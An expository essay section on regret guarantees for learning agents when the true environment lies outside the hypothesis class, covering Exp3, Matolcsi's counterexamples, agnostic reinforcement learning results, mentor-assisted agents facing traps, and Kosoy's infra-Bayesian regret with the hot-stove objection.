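The target is much weaker than finding the best arm. When a single hidden arm pays 1, the only correct lower bound in the class is zero everywhere, because a polynomial can't jump at one point. A learner that earns nothing therefore meets the target.

A different reply is to limit the number of arms, since Exp3's regret over T rounds with K arms is at most √(2TK ln K). If the rewards of two arms differ by no more than the distance between them, ten evenly spaced arms can approximate the whole interval. The best of the ten gives a reward at most 0.05 below that of the best arm overall. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most 500 by ignoring the other arms and 679 by having to learn which of the ten is best, for a total of about 0.12 a round. Using more arms over more rounds reduces this loss toward zero. The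 learner still needs an assumption that connects tried arms to untried ones, but assuming smoothness is far weaker than assuming a polynomial of known degree.

A finite set of policies can still be too large for these guarantees to help an agent much. An agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has 2²⁰, or about a million, policies. If it treats each policy as an arm, Exp3's regret bound falls to 0.1 per trial only after about 2.9 billion trials. Each trial must also start afresh, so that the policy used in one trial cannot affect the next.

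### Low regret inside a class promises nothing outside it

In reinforcement learning, a typical theorem guarantees that a policy has low regret in every environment in some class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that the policy may not behave sensibly outside that class, even if the class is broad.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One has a loss of 1 in every round and the other has a loss of 0, whatever the agent observes. The agent knows these losses. Each observation is 0 or 1, and the hypothesis class contains only bandits, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action. Matolcsi's policy plays the action with loss 1 as long as the observations follow the pattern 0101..., and switches permanently to the other action at the first deviation.

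In any bandit environment, the observations soon break the 0101... pattern. If they are fair coin flips, the policy plays the suboptimal action twice on average, and this average is at most 2.2 in any bandit environment. The policy therefore has tiny regret in every environment in the class. But in an environment that does produce 0101..., it plays the suboptimal action forever.

A larger class doesn't remove the problem. A machine with a few states can produce 0101..., so a class that contains all such machines rules out this policy. Matolcsi then changes the trigger to a sequence with ones at the square-free positions, those not divisible by any square above 1. Every finite-state hypothesis assigns an extremely low probability to a long stretch of this sequence, so the blind spot again does almost no harm under the hypotheses in the class. Matolcsi concedes that the policy looks contrived,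 but the worry is that the real world might produce a simple, orderly sequence like this trigger.

A stricter requirement is that the policy be Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the lowest expected loss under the agent's prior. If the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and some hypothesis in the prior allows every finite sequence, a Bayes-optimal policy never takes the action that incurs extra loss.

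This argument fails once the agent considers that its actions might affect what it observes. Suppose that some observations also lower the agent's reward, and that the observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises a long run of good observations if the agent plays the action that lowers its reward until a certain round. The promise is false, but a new one follows. If the agent's prior makes such messages improbable unless they are true, it keeps complying for a sizable part of its life. Traps are not the cause, because none of the agent's hypotheses involves irreversible harm.

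A regret bound that holds for every sequence, like those for expert advice, rules out all these failures. In Matolcsi's example, the exponentially weighted forecaster would play the worse action at most 59 times on average in 10,000 rounds, whether the observations read 0101..., follow the square-free numbers or contain false promises. The counterexample therefore works against guarantees that cover only a class of environments, and the theory of expert advice doesn't rely on such guarantees.

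But the same forecaster would also ignore the promises if they were true, and external regret would not include the rewards it missed. A learner that repeats each action for a batch of rounds could discover a true promise, but only if the reward arrived within the batch. The third argument therefore supports the same conclusion as the first, that guarantees for every sequence protect an agent only if its actions don't affect its observations. Otherwise, the agent needs some assumption about how its actions affect them.

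### The world may contain something that predicts the agent

In the *AXRP* interview, Kosoy argued that an agent cannot perfectly model something that predicts it, because an agent with such a model could look up the prediction and do the opposite. An environment with such a predictor is therefore outside the agent's hypothesis class. She said ordinary Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are computationally simple.

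*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* turns this into a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions with independent answers, each with a 50% chance of being yes. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. He wins $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he bets incorrectly.

Bob assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answer. Whatever probabilities he assigns, one of the two answers to the question before him must seem at least 50% likely. Betting on it seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents, so he always bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His real expected payoff is

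0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Bob keeps betting even after repeated losses, because after any update he still has a single probability distribution, and by the same argument he should bet. He would see the danger only if he believed that his bets change the answers.

If the game is repeated, a learner with a regret bound can avoid most of Bob's losses. It treats "bet as Bob would" and "refuse" as the two arms of a bandit. Refusing pays zero however Omega reacts, so external regret and policy regret are equal when measured against always refusing. By the version of Exp3's bound that Arora and colleagues use for opponents who react, the learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at most about $654, compared with $4,750 for Bob. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected loss is less than a cent a round.

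Kosoy accepts the general form of this reply. She writes that if time divides into episodes, with nothing carried over between them, an algorithm such as Exp3 can learn a finite set of hypotheses by treating each one as an arm. But the learner has to lose money before it learns to refuse bets, and the bound does not help in a single game. An agent that plans for the worst case, as in Kosoy's framework, refuses the first bet.

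Bob could also answer by flipping a coin that Omega can't foresee. He would then be right half the time whichever question Omega picks, and would gain 5 cents a round on average. Appel and Kosoy decline to assume that an agent has such a coin, since the agent's random number generator is part of the physical world and may be biased or readable. Exp3 also chooses at random, and the proof of its guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who foresees all its future choices. A learner that quits for good after losing $20 limits its losses even against that opponent, but it would miss any profitable bets that came later.

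When two learners of equal power try to model each other, both face the problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in which agents consult a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about agents with access to the same device. Kosoy objects that many reflective oracles exist and that all the agents must use the same one, as if somebody had designed the agents together.

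### Learning about computations that are too large to run

Pathak, the commenter who proposed the clique example, concluded from it that the difficulty of learning comes from the complexity of the whole class, not of each hypothesis. Kosoy replied that this is true but "mostly immaterial", because nobody can narrow down the class for a real agent in the same way. People need learning algorithms because they don't know most of what they want the agent to know, and even the part they do know would take too much work to write in.

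An agent must also do more than identify the right hypothesis. In the clique example, a learner that knows the box measures cliques still can't predict its answer for the next large graph. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that an agent needs a good plan for each hypothesis, and that computing one can be much harder than simulating the environment the hypothesis describes. Environments whose state is partly hidden are easy to simulate, but finding a nearly optimal policy for them is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently.

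A learner might still predict the results of large computations by studying those of smaller ones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) examined this approach in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* and proved that average regret is not a usable standard for it, because the learner has to wait ever longer to find out whether its predictions were right.

In their example, the learner predicts a first fair coin once, a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times and so on. It learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The loss is the squared error, so the best possible forecast, 50%, loses 0.25 each time. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. After four coins, the learner has made 1,111 predictions, 1,000 of them about the fourth. If the fourth coin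 lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, while the 50% forecaster has lost about 278.

If there is also a second gambler who always predicts tails, a learner would have to lean toward the correct side of every coin to keep its regret low against both. With fair coins, it will almost surely fail infinitely often. Each failure leaves it with a regret of at least 15% of the number of predictions so far, so its average regret can't tend to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues instead compare forecasters on sparse, independent subsequences of their predictions. Their algorithm converges to optimal predictions wherever one of its forecasters is optimal, but they left open how to match the best forecaster when none is. So with unlimited delays, their guarantee requires a correct forecaster, the assumption that agnostic learning was meant to remove.

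## Non-realizable learning for agents: theorems, impossibility results and Kosoy's alternative

Agnostic reinforcement learning applies the standard of agnostic PAC learning to agents. It usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state of an MDP, the agent takes an action, which yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state with fixed probabilities. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode of H steps. Given a class Π of policies, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best value in Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal policy.

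The strong assumption is that every episode starts afresh. Assuming an MDP adds little to it, because the state can include everything that has happened so far in the episode.

### Spanning capacity

A labeled example reveals the loss of every hypothesis, but an episode gives direct information only about policies that would have taken the same actions. With two actions and 20 steps, random actions match a given policy's in about one in a million episodes. For the hardest policy classes, the number of episodes needed to learn grows in proportion to the smallest of the number of policies, the number of state–action pairs and A^H, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode.

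*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the spanning capacity to identify easier policy classes. The spanning capacity C of a class Π is the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at any one step of any deterministic environment.

For example, suppose each policy in Π takes action 1 in one state and action 0 in all others. Even if there are billions of states, and therefore billions of policies, each policy departs from "always 0" at most once per episode. With 20 steps, the policies can reach at most 21 state–action pairs at any step, so C is 21. For the class of all policies, C can be as high as 2²⁰.

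The spanning capacity C determines learnability when the learner has a simulator, a program that returns a random reward and next state for any state and action. A large C makes learning slow. For example, if only one of the C reachable state-action pairs gives a reward, the learner needs about C episodes to find it, because each episode tests one pair.

A small C is enough because the learner can evaluate every policy in Π on the same small tree of simulated states. From the starting state, it simulates one next state for each action that some policy in Π would take, and it repeats this for H steps. The tree is a deterministic environment, so it has at most H × C state–action pairs, or 420 in the example. Each policy in Π follows one path through the tree, and the reward on that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. The learner can therefore use each tree like a labeled example,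 and about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees are enough.

An online learner, which can only run whole episodes from the start, can't build such a tree. Jia and colleagues prove this with an environment made of 2^(2H) "combination locks". Each episode puts the learner in a random lock. In a small share of the locks, following the best policy for all H steps raises the chance of a final reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The learner can't tell from the states whether it has made a wrong move. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock and try again, but an online learner almost never meets the same lock twice. As a result, no polynomial in C, H and 1/ε bounds the number of episodes online learning requires.

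Online learning becomes feasible if Π also has the sunflower property. This means that there is a small core set of policies, and every policy in Π acts like some core policy on any path that avoids a few states. The learner can then run the core policies and reuse the data to evaluate all the others. The class in the example has this property. Neither a small spanning capacity nor the sunflower property is enough alone, and Jia and colleagues leave open which condition is both necessary and sufficient.

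### Other kinds of access and other conditions

The spanning capacity is a worst case over environments, so a learner might learn faster in an easy one. A natural measure of ease is coverability. An environment has good coverability if a single distribution over states gives reasonable weight to every state that the policies in Π are likely to visit. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) asked which kinds of access to the environment let a learner benefit from good coverability.

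| Access | What the learner can do | Does good coverage make learning efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | Query any state and action | No, even if Π contains an optimal policy |
| Local simulator | Return to any state it has already seen | No, even if Π contains an optimal policy |
| Reset distribution | Start from random states that cover the environment well | No |
| Local simulator and reset distribution | Both of the above | Yes, in Block MDPs with a stronger form of coverage |

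In a Block MDP, a small number of hidden states generate a vast number of possible observations, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. A robot that sees camera images of a few rooms is a rough example. The successful algorithm builds a small MDP that reproduces the value of every policy in Π without modeling the observations.

The results for simulators show that learning can be infeasible even when the best policy is in the class, so non-realizability is not the only obstacle. The positive result is of limited use to agents in the physical world because they can rarely return to an earlier state.

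Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a condition on how the class fits the environment. Let V(π) be the expected cost of policy π, and let V* be the lowest cost in Π. Let G(π) be the largest reduction in cost, to first order, from shifting π toward another policy in Π. The condition is that every π in Π satisfies

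V(π) − V* ≤ νG(π) + ε₀

for some constants ν and ε₀. If no small shift within the class lowers the cost, π is already within ε₀ of the best policy in the class. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps therefore can't get stuck at a much worse one.

For an algorithm called conservative policy iteration, the excess cost after K steps is at most

8(2ν² + 1)h³/K + 2νε + ε₀,

where ε is the error in each step and h is the effective horizon, roughly the number of time steps over which costs matter. With h = 100 and ν = 1, it takes 24 million steps to reduce the first term to 1, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 100.

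The condition can hold when Π contains no optimal policy, but nothing ensures that ε₀ is small. Sherman and colleagues estimated ν while training neural networks on two control tasks and two simple video games. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. However, they took the lowest cost that each run reached as V* + ε₀. So for the video games, where training may have stopped at a local optimum, the estimates don't measure how much better the best policy in the class would have been.

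### Regret that grows with the distance from the truth

Another kind of theorem compares the learner with the optimal policy and adds a penalty for the distance between the hypothesis class and the truth. One such theorem is in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020), which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites as an example of existing results on non-realizable reinforcement learning.

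Their hypotheses are estimates of future reward that are linear in d features of the state and action. Take any such estimate for step t + 1, and use it to work out the value of each action at step t. This value is the immediate reward plus the expected estimate for the best next action. The result may no longer be linear in the features. The inherent Bellman error Δ is the largest gap between the result and the closest linear estimate, in the worst case over states, actions and initial estimates. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret over T episodes is at most

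Hd√T + H√d ΔT,

and a matching lower bound shows that neither term can be much smaller.

As T grows, the first term becomes negligible per episode, but the second stays constant. Suppose that H is 10, d is 25, Δ is 0.01 and no policy can earn more than 1 per episode. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the second term is 0.5 per episode, so an error of 0.01 in each planning step can reduce the reward by half the maximum. The second term overtakes the first after 250,000 episodes and eventually makes up almost all of the regret bound.

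Some linear term is unavoidable when the comparator is the optimal policy, because the class has an approximation error. But Δ measures the worst error over all states, and the bound multiplies it by H√d. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) objects that realistic approximations often work only in particular regions of the state space. A model that is excellent in ordinary situations but useless in rare ones has a large Δ, so the theorem guarantees very little for it.

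### Traps and asking for help

All of these theorems assume that the learner restarts after each episode. Without restarts, a learner can fail even if its class contains the true environment. Kosoy's example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has two environments. In the first, action A leads to a high reward forever and action B to a low reward forever. In the second, the effects are reversed.

If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, a learner that chooses A first with probability p has expected regret (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them. The class contains only these two environments, one of which is the true one, so traps are a separate problem from non-realizability. A Bayesian agent can still aim for the highest expected reward under its prior, but Kosoy notes that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when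 there are traps.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, avoid the impossibility by giving the agent a mentor. At any step, the agent may ask what the mentor would do in the current state, and it then takes that action. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state and never restart. They prove that the agent can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in T, even if the environment has traps.

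The proof builds on an earlier algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so the algorithm has to work for every pattern of dangers at once. Plaut and colleagues show that any agent with this property also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The result assumes that advice carries over between similar states. If the agent copies in one state what the mentor did in another, the probabilities of the next states may change only in proportion to the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also come from a class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the transitions are random enough that the next state never concentrates on a single point.

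The agent thus needs no model of the environment and doesn't have to observe its rewards. But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and the agent may follow its mentor into a trap. In 2019, Kosoy had published a regret bound for agents with outside help and finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues point out that the bound describes how regret depends on the agent's discount rate and doesn't imply that average regret vanishes over time.

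### Infra-Bayesian regret

Kosoy addresses non-realizability by weakening what counts as a hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian law is a partial hypothesis that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. After each action, it gives a convex set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. The environment may follow a different distribution from the set each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. A law is true if the environment always stays within these sets, so several laws can be true at once.

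The infra-Bayesian regret of a policy π under a law Λ is

max L(π, e) − min max L(π′, e),

where L(π, e) is the expected loss of policy π in environment e. Both maxima run over all environments e that obey Λ, and the minimum runs over all policies π′. Regret is thus the policy's worst-case loss under the law, minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve.

Agnostic reinforcement learning compares the learner with the best policy in a class, as that policy would perform in the actual environment, whereas Kosoy's version compares it with the best result that a true law guarantees. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every law in its class earns at least about as much as the most favorable true law guarantees. The class must still contain a true law, but a law can be a partial description of the environment, and a true partial description is much easier to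 find than a complete one.

In the game against tit-for-tat, for example, we can divide play into episodes of 10 rounds and use the law that the opponent cooperates whenever the learner cooperated in the previous round of the same episode. This law leaves everything else open, including the opponent's first move in each episode. The best policy under it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which guarantees 0 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 points per episode, or 2.9 a round. A learner with low regret under this law earns about 2.9 points a round against tit-for-tat, whereas a learner with low external regret earns about 1. The same guarantee holds against any other opponent who obeys the law, however long that opponent's memory. An opponent who never forgives a defection can break the law, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

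Infra-Bayesian regret can also be a weaker standard than external regret. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives rewards of 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, and the other arm always gives 0. A learner with low external regret averages about 0.5 per round. But a law that sets a minimum expected reward for each arm in every round can guarantee only 0, because the better arm gives 0 in half the rounds. A law with states could describe the alternation, but the class would have to include it.

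### What Appel and Kosoy proved

At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Appel and Kosoy presented regret bounds for classes of laws. They measure regret against the worst-case guarantee because of an earlier impossibility result, which showed that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length when the environment can choose its transitions within limits.

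Their learner uses a simulated prediction market to forecast the results of each action. Each law has a bettor, who profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the set the law allows. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true law. With N laws, the total forecasting error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ.

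But forecasts can agree with the true laws and still be too optimistic. If an arm's reward is 0.8 and the law is that the reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the law but is too high. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward.

The learner then chooses its actions to balance reward against information. How hard this is depends on what Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward the learner must risk, in the worst case, while some laws remain within a distance ε of its forecasts. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the forecasting errors grow slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

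For laws with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. The previous best bound grew like T^(2/3). The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret is an open question. The bound doesn't solve the problem of traps, because losses caused by the learner's actions in earlier episodes don't count as regret. The environment can respond to those actions with lower rewards in later episodes, as long as it obeys the law.

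Planning for the worst case can also lead to worse results when the worst case is unlikely. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two-armed bandits in which the arm with the higher reward sometimes carried a risk of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with 610 for a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong. But when nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior was right, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

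### The hot-stove objection

Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesianism's regret bounds don't guarantee that an agent will learn not to touch a hot stove. People learn this without a complete model of the world, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to capture that kind of learning.

Suppose that observation 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, observation 0 gives no loss, and touching the stove always adds 1. The agent has the 0101... flaw described earlier, so it touches the stove until that pattern breaks. If a law allows any observations, the worst environment produces 1 in every round, for a loss of 10 a round. An environment that produces 0101... keeps the agent touching the stove, but the loss is only 5 + 1 = 6 a round on average. The flaw therefore has almost no effect on the worst-case loss, and the policy has low regret. If the law limits how often 1 can occur, the pattern soon breaks. But if the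 real environment produces 0101..., the agent never stops touching the stove.

In Matolcsi's story, the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. Things are now going better than in the worst case, so the agent can touch the stove and still meet its regret bound.

Partial laws do remove some blind spots. No finite-state hypothesis describes the sequence with ones at the square-free positions, but a simple law captures part of it by requiring every fourth and every ninth observation to be 0 and leaving the rest open. Under this law, an agent that avoids the stove loses at most about 6.67 a round. An agent that touches the stove whenever it sees the square-free sequence could lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a round. That agent has substantial regret under the law, so a low-regret learner can't behave this way.

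The protection depends on having laws that explain most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi considered adding laws that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, but found no workable version. A limit over any fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer, and a limit over the agent's whole life would take much of that life to test.

Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. But she expects a natural algorithm to pick a hypothesis that fits the observations and follow its best policy. Such an algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. This behavior depends on the algorithm and isn't guaranteed by the regret bound, so Kosoy looked for a stronger formal requirement that would guarantee it. She found a flaw in her first proposal.

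She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because doing so could always help in some way it hasn't tested. Matolcsi accepts that every agent has to explore and that the problem may be unavoidable. But the agent in the story has already burned its hand many times and loses its guarantee only because the weather improved.
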